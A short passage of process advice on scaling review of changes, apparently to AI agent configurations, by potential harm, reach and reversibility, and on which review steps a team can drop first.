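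The level of review should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, how many people it would affect, and how quickly someone would notice and reverse it. The number of changed lines shouldn't decide it, since a single line can let an agent delete files. A prototype that only its developers use rarely needs more than the first level. If a line is already doing harm, one other person can approve its removal at once, and the team can do a full review the next day.

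Between these levels, a team can drop steps one at a time. The estimate of missed defects is the first to drop, because a team learns little from it about a single change. Dropping the second reader saves an hour, but by Hatton's figures a single reader misses about 30% of the faults a pair would find. The author's statement should stay even in a short review, because it takes 15 minutes and a reader can't recognise some defects without it.
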